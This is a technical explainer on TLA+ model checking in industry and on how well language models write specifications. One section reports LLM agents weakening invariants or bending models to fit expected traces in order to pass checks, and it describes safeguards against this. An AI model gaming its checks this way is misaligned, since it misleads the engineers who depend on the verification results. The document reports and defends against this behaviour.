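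## What has TLA+ found in real distributed systems, and how is a specification tied to code?

Much of the public record comes from Amazon Web Services, where engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. By the time Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) wrote *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, seven teams were using it and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. They give results for six components:

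| System | Component | Specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | Three bugs |
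| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | No bugs found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | One bug, and a safe optimisation |

That makes ten bugs in existing designs, plus more in changes the engineers were considering.

Tim Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several errors in early versions of the design. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines with eight cores each, found that the database could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps. A random test with only two equally likely choices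 at each step would follow that exact path about once in 34 billion runs, although other paths might lead to the same failure.

Bogdan Munteanu's first specification was of an S3 algorithm with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. That alone proves little, since Munteanu knew what he was looking for, but TLC also found a trace in which the problem still occurred after a fix his team had designed and reviewed. A stronger fix then passed TLC's checks. In another case, two engineers independently specified the same algorithm in different styles, and both found the same critical bug.

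The bug that TLC missed was a liveness bug in the lock manager's data structure. Nobody had asked TLC to check liveness.

### Amazon's account ten years later

Newcombe and colleagues reported that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. In 2025, however, Brooker and Desai reported in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that as use spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming. Both accounts can be true, since many of the early users had chosen to try it.

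Since 2019, AWS has developed P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send one another messages. The teams behind S3, DynamoDB and several other services use it. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest completed write, and found several design bugs early. Amazon's more recent successes are therefore evidence for model checking in general, and only partly for TLA+.

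Model checking also lets engineers speed up a system and check that its design is still safe. Engineers modelled the transaction commit protocol of Aurora, another Amazon database, in both P and TLA+, and through this work found a way to cut a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half.

Some failures don't fit the method well. Suppose a server slows briefly, and its clients time out and retry. The retries add load, which slows the server further. No step violates the design, and the system may still make progress, but its users don't get responses in a reasonable time. Brooker and Desai call such failures *metastable* when the system cannot recover without intervention, such as a large cut in load. They rank metastable failures among the main causes of cloud outages and study them mostly by simulation.

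A check also covers only the component that somebody modelled. The October 2025 outage began outside the replication algorithm that Rath had checked.

### Microsoft's consensus protocol

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs several servers, each with a copy of the same transaction log. The servers elect a leader for a numbered *term*. The leader sends new entries to the other servers, its followers, and an entry is *committed*, or final, once a majority of servers has it. CCF's engineers started from Raft, a published algorithm for this task, but changed it heavily, and nobody had proved their version correct. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes six serious bugs in that version and how the engineers found them.

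| Bug | How the engineers found it |
|---|---|
| Votes counted over the old and new groups of servers combined | Exhaustive model checking for 48 hours on 128 cores |
| A leader could commit entries from earlier terms too soon | Comparing the code with the specification, although simulation later found a fault in the first fix |
| A leader could commit entries after a follower's rejection | Trace validation, then simulation |
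| Followers could erase committed entries | Investigating test runs that failed trace validation |
| Followers could acknowledge entries that might differ from the leader's | Trace validation, while working on the erased entries |
| A server being removed could stop responding too early | Simulation, after the engineers had made the specification match the code |

Trace validation means checking logs of the real program against the specification, as explained below.

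The vote-counting bug is the two-leader error described earlier, and it arises when the group changes. Suppose the old group is A, B and C, and the new group is C, D and E. A candidate that has received notice of the change should need a majority of each group. The code required only a majority of all five, so votes from A, D and E were enough. Another candidate that had not yet received the notice could win with B and C. Both would then lead in the same term.

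This bug was in production but caused no harm, because the operators added and removed servers one at a time. If a group of servers A, B and C adds only D, any majority of the four shares a server with any majority of the original three, and that server votes only once per term. A change in how the operators worked could have exposed the bug.

Model checking covered about 100 million states of the consensus specification, while tests of the code covered about ten thousand at most. But checking the specification alone found only the vote-counting bug. The engineers found the other five while making the specification and the code agree.

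### How far to trust this record

Most published cases are successes reported by the people who achieved them. Newcombe and colleagues worked at Amazon, and Kuppe, the TLC developer, helped check CCF. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA+* relays a similar account from Intel. In the parts of its chips that engineers had checked before detailed hardware design, only one bug of a certain class reached the finished chips. That bug came from an unfounded assurance that some logic would never interact with particular protocols.

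These accounts are good evidence that model checking finds real design bugs, because each bug comes with a trace that engineers could inspect, and CCF's engineers also reproduced several of the bugs in tests of the code. They are weaker evidence about how often the method is worth the effort. None compares similar teams with and without TLA+, and they rarely report how many teams tried it and stopped. Newcombe and colleagues say they would not have found some of the bugs any other way, but this is the untested judgement of experienced engineers.

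### What if the code departs from the specification?

Amazon engineers' most common question about TLA+ was how anyone knows that the code implements the design TLC has checked. Newcombe and colleagues answered that they did not know, but argued that checking was still worthwhile because code that faithfully follows a broken design is also broken, and because a good invariant can become an assertion in the code.

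Even when a specification is correct, the code may not match it. CCF's premature-commit bug arose because the programmers left out a condition in the published description of Raft, so checking Raft's specification could not have revealed it. Antithesis, which sells software testing and so has an interest in the point, found bugs in several Raft implementations despite Raft's sound design. It adds that a formal specification seldom covers everything an implementation does. The code also keeps changing after the specification is written, as MongoDB (2025) points out. With LLM agents, even the code does not determine which action the LLM will choose.

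Engineers have three main ways to narrow the gap between the model and the code. They can check logs from the code against the model, generate tests from the model and run them on the code, or prove the code itself correct.

### Trace validation

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, turn the comparison into a search that TLC can perform.

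1. The programmer adds log statements where the program completes a step of the specification, such as sending a message, taking a lock or writing to storage.
2. Each log line records a time, the name of the action, and new values for some of the specification's variables. A script merges the logs of all the processes in order of time.
3. The engineer writes a *trace specification*, which is the original specification with the extra condition that each step must match the next line of the log.
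4. TLC searches for a behaviour that matches every line.

The program passes if at least one behaviour fits the whole log. TLC fills in any variables the log leaves out by trying every value the specification allows.

#### A log from the two agents

Suppose the two agents that share a count produce this log, where `x` is the count after each step:

```
1  {"event": "Read",  "agent": "A", "x": 0}
2  {"event": "Read",  "agent": "B", "x": 0}
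3  {"event": "Write", "agent": "A", "x": 1}
4  {"event": "Write", "agent": "B", "x": 1}
```

The trace specification needs one new variable, `l`, for the number of the next line to match. Here is its core, without the declarations or the code that loads the log:

```
TraceInit == Init /\ l = 1

Matches(name, a) == /\ l <= Len(Log)
                    /\ Log[l].event = name
                    /\ Log[l].agent = a
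                    /\ x' = Log[l].x
                    /\ l' = l + 1

TraceNext == \E a \in Agents :
                \/ Matches("Read", a)  /\ Read(a)
                \/ Matches("Write", a) /\ Write(a)
```

`Matches` checks that the current log line names this action and agent, sets the new count to the logged value, and moves to the next line. `Read(a)` and `Write(a)` are the original actions, so every step must satisfy both the log and the specification.

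This log passes against the original `Counter` specification. TLC matches all four lines even though the agents lost an update, because `Counter` allows lost updates. Trace validation checks only that the program does what its specification allows. TLC checks separately whether the specification meets its requirements, by checking `Correct`.

The repaired specification, in which an agent with an outdated number has to retry, gives a different result. (`TraceNext` needs a third line for `Retry`.)

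| Line | What the repaired specification requires | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, count 0 | A is at "read" | Yes |
| B reads, count 0 | B is at "read" | Yes |
| A writes, count 1 | The count equals A's number, and 0 = 0 | Yes |
| B writes, count 1 | The count equals B's number, but 1 is not 0 | No |

Because no behaviour fits the log, TLC has no ordinary counterexample to print. It can instead show the longest partial match, which here ends after line 3, with the count at 1 and B holding an outdated 0. The engineer then has to find out why the next line does not fit. The code may never compare the two numbers, or may compare them too early. Alternatively, the store may have correctly refused B's write but the log statement recorded the attempt as a write, in which case only the logging is wrong.

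A log that records too little can pass when it should fail. Suppose the program recorded only the counts 0, 0, 1 and 1. TLC could match the last line to a retry by B, which leaves the count at 1, so it would accept the log even if B had overwritten A's update. Cirstea and colleagues warn of such false acceptances and give the extreme case of a log that records only the number of steps.

#### How much to log

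Leaving information out also makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues measured this for two-phase commit, a protocol in which a manager gets several databases to all commit a transaction or all abort it. For one valid log of 90 lines from 16 databases, TLC explored these numbers of states:

| What the log recorded | Breadth-first search | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| All variables and events | 91 | 91 |
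| Events with their arguments | 205,000 | 107 |
| Variables only | Unfinished after an hour | 270 |
| Names of events only | Unfinished after an hour | 557,000 |

Depth-first search follows one behaviour as far as it can before trying another. This helps because one complete match is enough to validate a log, whereas breadth-first search extends every partial match in parallel. For a second specification of CCF, which describes what clients can observe, Howard and colleagues found that switching to depth-first search cut the time to validate a log from about an hour to less than a second.

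A log doesn't always need to include the variables. In a key-value store that Cirstea and colleagues tested, the events and their arguments determined the values of all the variables, so logging the variables as well didn't change the number of states.

### What trace validation found in practice

Cirstea and colleagues applied the method to six systems, including CCF and two other implementations of Raft. In each system, they quickly found runs that the specification did not allow. Not all of those mismatches were bugs in the code.

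Their program for detecting when a group of computers has finished its work shows the variety. It has about 500 lines of code, and trace validation exposed four differences from an existing specification:

- The specification passed a token between computers in one step, but the program logged sending and receiving it separately.
- The program noticed that a computer had finished and sent the token in one step, but the specification used two.
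- The program let a computer send itself a message, which the specification forbade.
- The computers kept passing the token after every computer except the one that started the process had finished.

Of these differences, only the unnecessary passing of the token was an error in the program. Better logging resolved the two differences in step size. According to the paper, changing either the program or the specification could resolve the difference over messages. The program has since passed thousands of checks.

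Programs and specifications often differ in step size because programmers combine steps for speed. If the two agents' program logged a read and a write as one event, the engineer could log them separately or add a step to the trace specification that performs `Read(a)` and then `Write(a)` without a visible state between them. TLC gained support for such combined steps as part of this work.

Trace validation also found plausible shortcuts that fail only when something goes wrong. In two-phase commit, the manager could count the databases' ready messages instead of recording which databases sent them. If a database resends its message after a timeout, the manager may count it twice and commit too early. TLC found this bug in less than a minute with 16 databases, even when the log contained only event names.

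The CCF engineers added 15 log statements and adapted their test program in about a day. Getting most of the logs to pass then took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Much of that time went into extending TLC and working out whether each mismatch came from the code or the specification. Trace validation for the specification of what clients can observe took about one engineer-week.

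CCF's existing tests already triggered the bug that let followers erase committed entries, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation revealed more from the same test runs because it compares every logged step with the specification, while a conventional test checks conditions only at the points its writer chose. CCF now runs trace validation automatically as the code changes. SysMoBench, a benchmark of TLA+ specifications written by LLMs, scores them partly on how well they match logs of real systems.

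In a rare published failure, Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020) tried to check logs from MongoDB's database server against a TLA+ specification of how the server replicates data. *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation* reports that the team cancelled the project because it was taking more effort than it was worth. According to sysdesign-wiki, a third-party summary of MongoDB's later account, the team spent ten weeks on it.

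Cirstea and colleagues blame the difficulty of recording a consistent state of the server and of matching the size of its steps to the specification's. They think the team could have let TLC infer the missing values and combine steps. CCF's later success supports this explanation, but CCF also had a test program that ran its servers in a controlled order with a single clock. A team without such a program may still find the method laborious.

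Trace validation checks only recorded runs, so a system can still violate its specification in other runs even when every log passes. Because the logs are finite, it also cannot check liveness. Collecting logs from live systems can cover more runs. Amazon's PObserve, built in 2023, compares logs from both testing and production with specifications written in P. It checks the logs after the system has run, so it can report a forbidden step but not prevent it.

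### Tests generated from the model

Engineers can also use a model to generate tests for the code. TLC lists the behaviours of a small model, and a program turns each one into a test with a starting state, a sequence of steps and an expected result. If the code produces a different result, either the code or the model is wrong.

The repaired model of the two agents has six complete behaviours, and in four of them one agent has to retry. Each behaviour becomes a test that should end with a count of 2. In the four tests with a retry, the test program must pause one agent between its read and its write while the other writes. Generated tests therefore require control over the order of steps, which trace validation doesn't need because it works from a record of that order.

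This suits code whose result depends on its inputs more than on timing. MongoDB's second attempt in 2020 used Realm Sync, which lets a mobile app edit data offline and merges conflicting edits later. The team modelled the merging rules in TLA+, listed the model's behaviours and generated a test from each. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, this produced 4,913 tests that exercised every branch of the code being tested. According to the sysdesign-wiki summary, the tests also exposed a real bug, in which the program called itself forever when one edit swapped two items and another moved one of them.

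Engineers can apply the same idea to a single counterexample by turning it into a test. Simulation produced a 34-state trace in which CCF's leader committed entries after a rejection. The engineers translated the trace by hand into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real code had the bug.

The tests still cover only the bounds of the model that produced them.

### Proving the code itself

The strongest way to tie a specification to code is to prove that the code meets it, with a proof that a computer checks. Such a proof covers every run, including those no test would reach, provided its assumptions hold. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well those assumptions held in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The systems' developers verified the code with Dafny or Coq, tools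 for writing programs together with their proofs, rather than with TLA+.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with faulty networks and disks, and checking whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
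| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported that a program was correct when the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| The distributed protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the study. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a one-year period for four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve of the reports concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough because the systems without proofs were much larger and had many more users, but it suggests that the proofs worked on the part they covered.

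A protocol bug can survive a proof only if the programmer makes an error in the code and the specification or proof tool contains a matching error that hides it. The connecting code was not verified, so one mistake was enough to cause a bug. Verdi's code, for example, assumed that a single call to the operating system would always return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the study found no bugs in its connecting code.

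One of the eleven bugs was in code generated from a verified program. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of memory while building the list of missing entries and crashed. The function that built the list was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The specification bugs resemble the vacuous passes that TLC can produce. In Chapar, one assertion repeated the condition under which the program reached it, so it could never fail. IronFleet's code discarded repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, because they understood the guarantee differently. Deliberately breaking the code showed what the specification did not require, as planting a bug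 in a TLA+ model can.

Fonseca and colleagues caution against generalising too far from their small sample of three prototypes and 16 bugs. They recommend concentrating testing where verified code meets everything else. In these systems, the code at that boundary was typically only a few hundred lines, and their tests for it and for the verification tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Proof still takes a lot of work. Verdi's version of Raft has about 1,000 lines of implementation and about 30,000 lines of proof for its main safety property, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington, where Verdi was developed. Existing systems are even harder to prove correct because their code was not written with proof in mind. CCF's team had 63,000 lines of C++ and chose trace validation partly to avoid rewriting them.

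Amazon reserves proofs for smaller components where a single error could cause a security breach. Its engineers proved key properties of Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the computers that run them. For Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, they proved security properties of an implementation written in Dafny. The production version is written in Rust, so they run both versions on the same inputs and compare the answers.

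## Can language models write correct TLA+ specifications?

The time it takes to write specifications has limited their use. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that they previously spent months specifying ZooKeeper, which coordinates distributed programs, and Asterinas, an operating system. A team that rearranges its AI agents every few weeks could not keep its specifications current at that pace, so several studies of agent systems have an LLM write them. TraceFix, for example, has an LLM draft a coordination protocol and revise it after each counterexample. TLC's result is then reliable only if the LLM's specification is correct.

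A specification can pass or fail four separate tests.

| Test | What decides it | A version of the two-agent counter that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses | SANY, the TLA+ parser | One with a semicolon after every line |
| TLC can run it | TLC | One that says only `x' > local[a]` about the new count |
| It matches the real system | Logs of the real code | One that reads and writes in a single step |
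| It states the right properties | A person, or a planted bug | One whose only invariant is `x >= 0` |

TLC reports no error for the last two versions, even though the real agents still lose updates.

### Parsing and running

The lowest published scores are in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), from Loyola University Chicago. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues collected 205 public specifications and asked 30 LLMs to write the TLA+ for some of them from their English comments. At best, 26.6 per cent of the results parsed and 8.6 per cent passed TLC.

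These figures are averages over 25 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), many of them small. Each model tried 26 test specifications once with each of four kinds of prompt. The 26.6 per cent that parsed came from a prompt with three worked examples. The 8.6 per cent that passed TLC came from a prompt that also guided the model through the parts of a module. With that second prompt, 24.9 per cent parsed, so about a third of the specifications that parsed also passed TLC.

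With the other three prompts, no specification passed TLC. But according to the paper's breakdown, at least 97 per cent of those failures came from problems with the test setup, such as modules that TLC could not find, so these results are weak evidence of the models' ability. In a separate test of GPT-5 with the three-example prompt, all 26 specifications parsed and seven passed TLC.

None of the models could run the parser, read its message and try again. Bisharat and colleagues sort the recurring errors into five types, and a parser would catch many of them:

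- mathematical symbols such as ∧, where the study's parser required `/\`
- syntax from other languages, such as semicolons
- the model's reasoning or formatting marks left in the file
- output of the wrong length, in one case nearly ten times too long
- structural errors, such as a missing line of equals signs at the end of the module

Access to tools makes a large difference. In Wayne's 2025 experiments for Computer Things, Claude 3.7 could run the parser and used it to fix every syntax error in a file. It also added the right `UNCHANGED` clause to every action. But when it rewrote a single-process specification to cover several processes, it ignored the race conditions this created.

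The Loyola group's next study, *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a score depends on the grading. Three leading LLMs of 2025 each wrote 100 specifications from descriptions, again without tools. Of those by the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 87 parsed and 16 passed TLC. Most failures came from mismatched names, because the grader ran every specification with a fixed configuration file. One model's hour clock failed partly because it called its main formula `Spec` where the file used `HC`. When the prompt supplied the names, the three models' combined pass rate rose from 10.0 to 18.7 per cent.

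Some specifications also passed without being meaningfully tested. Of the 30 that passed when the names were not given, nine never left their initial state and another nine checked only that the variables had the right types. Excluding these 18 lowers the pass rate from 10 to 4 per cent.

The paper also reports an even lower figure, 1.7 per cent, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers replaced each invariant with `TRUE` and counted a pass as meaningful only if TLC then failed. Removing a requirement cannot create a violation, so the second run can fail only if the module also uses the invariant somewhere else, for example to define its starting states. Planting a bug in an action would be a better test of whether the invariant detects anything.

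### Matching the real system

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, test whether an LLM can model code that already exists. Their benchmark has eleven systems:

| Source | Systems | Lines of code in each |
|---|---|---|
| Asterinas | Three kinds of lock and a ring buffer | 186 to 615 |
| Distributed systems | Etcd Raft, Redis Raft, Xline CURP, ZooKeeper leader election | 2,159 to 5,360 |
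| Programs generated by the PGo compiler | A queue, a lock server and a Raft key-value store | 175 to 3,163 |

Each specification goes through four phases:

1. *Syntax.* SANY has to accept the whole module. If it accepts only the separate actions, the score is 50 per cent and the evaluation stops.
2. *Runtime.* The score is the share of actions that TLC reaches and runs without an error.
3. *Conformance.* Trace validation compares the specification with logs of the real system, and the score is the share of logged actions that match.
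4. *Invariants.* TLC checks safety and liveness properties that the benchmark supplies. A separate LLM rewrites them using the specification's own variable names.

The paper tested models from 2025. The team reran the tests with eleven newer LLMs and reported the results in May 2026 on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers. Most scored close to 100 per cent on syntax, while runtime scores ranged from 30 to 92 per cent. The leading models averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. Individual invariant scores ranged from 16 to 81 per cent, with Gemini 3.1 scoring highest.

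Larger systems are harder for models to specify. Nearly every model did well on the Asterinas locks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 25 per cent overall on Redis Raft and on CURP, a replication protocol.

The team attributes this to LLMs writing down the textbook version of a protocol. When the researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd's implementation of Raft, it produced a specification that passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but closely resembled the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with Etcd.

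#### Checking one step at a time

The rerun uses *transition validation* to locate such errors. It cuts a log into windows, each containing the state before a step, the name of the action, and the state after it. TLC checks separately for each window whether the action can lead from the first state to the second, and each action gets its own pass rate. Because each window starts from a logged state, TLC can still check the rest of the log after an early mismatch.

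The SIGOPS article gives two errors from a specification of ZooKeeper's leader election by Claude Sonnet. In this election, servers exchange votes and may change their minds from one round to the next. ZooKeeper stores the votes a server has received by sender, so a new vote from the same sender replaces the old one. Sonnet added each vote to a growing set:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
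```

Suppose server B votes for D and later switches to E. The window for the second message looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | B votes for D | B votes for E |
| Specification | B votes for D | B votes for D, and B votes for E |

The window fails because the two final states differ. If the specification later counts votes to find a majority, D may win with support it has already lost.

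The second error concerns the round number. Each server keeps a clock that records its current round. If it receives a message from a later round, it first raises its clock to match and then processes the message. Sonnet turned this sequence into a single guard:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

When a server at round 1 receives a message from round 2, the guard becomes 2 <= 1, which is false, so the server in the specification can't process the message. Real servers process such messages in every election. In the real system, an earlier step makes the condition true before the server handles the vote.

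The first error adds states that ZooKeeper can never reach, so TLC may report a violation that cannot happen. TLC may also miss a real bug, because the second error removes states that ZooKeeper does reach.

Transition validation has gaps too. In one run, the logs did not cover one operation of an Asterinas lock, so there were no windows for checking that operation's action. Logs also simplify the state. For example, a log that records only a list's length and the term of its last entry cannot be used to confirm a step that depends on an entry in the middle. Finally, an action that allowed any change would pass every window, so the benchmark also needs the invariant phase.

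#### What the benchmark leaves to people

The tasks tell the LLM which actions to model and which details to ignore. In a blog review of the paper, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas calls making this choice the hardest skill in TLA+. The benchmark also supplies the invariants, which he considers the most difficult part of a specification for both LLMs and people to write. A high score therefore doesn't show that an LLM can specify an unfamiliar system without help.

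He also worries that conformance scores may penalise good abstraction. A specification that follows the code line by line matches the logs easily, but one that omits irrelevant steps needs a more complicated comparison. The scoring tries to infer steps that the code did not log, but a specification coarser than the logs can still lose marks. Since five of the seven distributed systems involve consensus or leader election, the scores may not generalise well to other kinds of design.

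### Specula

The SysMoBench team also develops Specula, an agent that writes TLA+ specifications of existing code. An early version won the first TLA+ GenAI Challenge, according to the mailing-list post *Presentation of the TLAi+ Challenge Winning Project*. That version still needed about an hour and a half of human work to specify Raft, as Bisharat and colleagues report. The 2026 version runs without human help:

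1. Coding agents infer invariants from the code, tests, documentation and bug reports, and must give the source of each one.
2. They write a model that includes whatever those invariants depend on. For a concurrent hash table, for example, the model includes the state of each slot but omits the hash function.
3. They add logging to the code, collect traces, and repair the model or the logging until the two agree.
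4. TLC searches for violations, and Specula tries to reproduce each one in the real code.

The SIGOPS article claims full conformance and invariant scores for Specula on the current SysMoBench tasks. The team measured these scores on its own benchmark and leaderboard, and the article cites no independent test. Specula can run TLC and trace validation without limit, while the LLMs in the rerun could use neither. The gap between 46 and 100 per cent may therefore come more from tools and repeated attempts than from differences between the underlying models.

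The bugs are better evidence. In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Specula, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, had found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems. They had reported 89 to the projects, which had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The team says none of the 249 are false positives, because Specula reproduced every one in real code. Reproducing a behaviour shows that the code can do it, but whether it is a bug depends on what the code was supposed to do, and the team had not yet reported the other 160 to the projects.

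### Stating the right properties

MongoDB is an example of why requirements are hard to infer. In standard Raft, a committed entry must already be in durable storage, and Specula wrote that invariant for Etcd. But MongoDB can be configured to report an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory, so the same invariant would raise a false alarm. Specula found this change in MongoDB's revision history and required only that a committed entry be in the server's own log.

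Inexperienced users seem to get much less from an LLM. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), Wayne reports that 4 per cent of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and that nearly every LLM-written specification he sees has weak properties. In one, a single action detects an attack and sets the decision to "block", and the invariant is that the decision is "block" if the system has detected an attack. This could fail only if somebody forgot a line or a guard. Wayne argues that the valuable properties are those that can fail because of concurrency or a problem several steps earlier.

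Wayne's counterexample comes from Cheng Huang, an experienced specifier who used an LLM to write a specification of a storage system. One of its properties requires every read to return a version at least as new as any previously committed version of the same data. A race between a read and a write could violate this property. To explain the better result, Wayne suggests that Huang may know how to use LLMs more effectively, or that the LLM may have benefited from an existing specification of the same system in the language P.

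Huang has since packaged his procedure as an agent for others to use. His blog post *Lamport Agent* describes applying it to 3FS, a distributed file system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. 3FS keeps several copies of each piece of data and can serve a read from any of them. If that copy has an unfinished write, its server must first query the last server in the chain for the latest committed version. The agent made a six-phase plan, starting with the system's normal operation and then its failures. In the third phase, before writing any TLA+, it produced seven safety invariants and one liveness property. It corrected its own errors in syntax and logic, and argued with Huang about the design. Because the agent's developer ran this demonstration on only one system, it shows what an expert can achieve with the agent but is little evidence of how it would serve a beginner.

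Language models repeatedly struggle with liveness. In March 2026, Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, even with explicit instructions. In the original SysMoBench results, the specifications violated 41.9 per cent of the liveness properties but only 8.3 per cent of the safety properties. Demirbas notes that missing or incorrect fairness conditions caused most of these liveness failures. An assumption that is too strong, such as strong fairness on a reviewer's approval, is harder to notice than a missing one because it makes the property pass, whereas a missing fairness condition tends to cause a visible failure.

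### Proofs from existing specifications

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, October 2026) starts from existing specifications. The system translates a specification and one of its properties into Verus, a proof tool for the programming language Rust. An LLM then tries to write a proof that Verus accepts.

The researchers began with 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property. A rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable translations, and the LLM proved 3,094, about 60 per cent of the usable translations and 19 per cent of the original pairs. A second translator, an LLM agent whose work another LLM checked, produced 12,352 usable translations. The prover completed proofs for 492 of the 500 it tried, but the researchers had chosen those 500 from pairs they had already proved with the first translator, so the success rate would probably be lower on the rest.

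The team then gave eleven LLMs 40 provable tasks. Each model had three runs at each task, with up to ten attempts per run and the verifier's errors as feedback, and a task counted as solved if any run succeeded. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro each solved all 40, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none. Liveness tasks were again the hardest. With the rule-based translations, the eleven models together solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other three types.

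A proof covers only the translated specification, and neither translator is guaranteed to preserve the original's meaning. The LLM translator may also add assumptions that the original left implicit, and Strelbytska and colleagues have no reliable way to decide which additions are fair. For the repaired counter, it would be fair to assume that there are two agents, because the configuration file already sets that number, but assuming that no agent reads while another is about to write would be unfair because it rules out the race.

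The system also can't reliably tell a false property from one that is merely hard to prove. An LLM can avoid a difficult proof by declaring the property false, so a second LLM checks such claims. In one run, the second LLM rejected such a claim, and the first then found a proof. The proofs do not yet cover any running code, and the team leaves that to future work.

### Could the model weaken a property to get a pass?

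An LLM that is rewarded for passing may find an easier way to pass than fixing the design. Cheng and colleagues call this a severe problem even with the strongest LLMs, and describe agents that weaken invariants or adjust a model merely to fit the expected traces. Wayne saw similar behaviour when Claude 3.7 proposed either permitting a race or assuming it could not happen. Neither source gives a rate, so it is unclear how common this is when nobody is looking for it.

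Specula's main defence is to combine trace validation with model checking. Trace validation rejects a model that forbids something the real system did, and model checking rejects one that allows a forbidden state. The counter shows what this catches and what it misses:

| What the LLM changes | Trace validation | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| The model allows any step at all | Passes | Fails |
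| The model forbids the race | Fails if a log contains the race | Passes |
| The invariant becomes `x >= 0` | Passes | Passes |

The combination protects against errors in the model but not in the invariant. Specula's requirement that agents give a source for each invariant helps, as it did in the MongoDB case, but an invariant inferred from code may still repeat the programmer's mistake.

An LLM's incentive to weaken an invariant also depends on its task. Specula looks for bugs and has to reproduce them, so a weaker invariant usually means it finds fewer. When an LLM designs a new agent protocol, the goal is for TLC to report no errors, and a weaker invariant makes that easier. There may also be no running system yet, so there are no logs to compare with the model.

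*TLA-Verus* uses stricter controls. The prover may add to a proof, but scripts reject any change to the statement being proved and any command that tells Verus to accept a claim without proof. The scripts run under a separate user account, so the LLM cannot edit them. An engineer can do much the same in TLA+ by writing or approving the properties first and keeping them in a file the LLM cannot change.

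Even in a locked file, the properties can pass vacuously, because they refer to variables that the LLM controls. The file should therefore also contain a few deliberately false claims, such as `NeverFinish`, for TLC to refute.

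## How is an AI agent system turned into a model that can be checked?

Nobody can write a formula that predicts an LLM's next output, and a model of an agent system does not need one. The engineer models the program around the LLM exactly, including its queues, locks, permissions, budgets and retry rules. The LLM becomes a nondeterministic choice among the actions it could take. In TLA+ it may shrink to a single line:

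```
LLMStep(a) == \E t \in Permitted[a] : Propose(a, t)
```

This is true of any step in which agent a proposes a call to a tool t that it may use. TLC tries every such tool in every state where the agent can act. Xia and colleagues check their protocols this way, exploring every branch within the limits they set rather than a sample of branches.

The approach works because the surrounding program usually reduces the LLM's output to a few cases. However long the output is, the program treats it as a recognised tool call, a final answer, or text it cannot parse. If the TLA+ model includes all of these cases, TLC checks a step for anything the LLM might write. A safety property that passes then holds in the model whichever LLM is used, so replacing the LLM does not require a new check.

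Letting the modeled LLM choose any action has two drawbacks. TLC may report a path that a real LLM would rarely take, such as calling the same tool until the budget runs out. The modeled LLM may also never finish, so a liveness property needs either a limit in the program, such as a maximum number of turns, or an assumption about the LLM, like the assumption that the reviewer eventually approves.

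### What goes into the state

A detail belongs in the state if a guard or a property depends on it. Everything else can go.

| Part of the system | In the state | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Which are queued, active or finished | The wording of the request |
| Locks | Who holds each one | How the program stores them |
| Permissions | Which tools each agent may use | Why somebody granted them |
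| Budget and retries | How many are left | Prices and waiting times |
| Documents | A version number or a status such as "approved" | The text |
| The LLM | How far its agent has got | Prompts, reasoning and quality of output |

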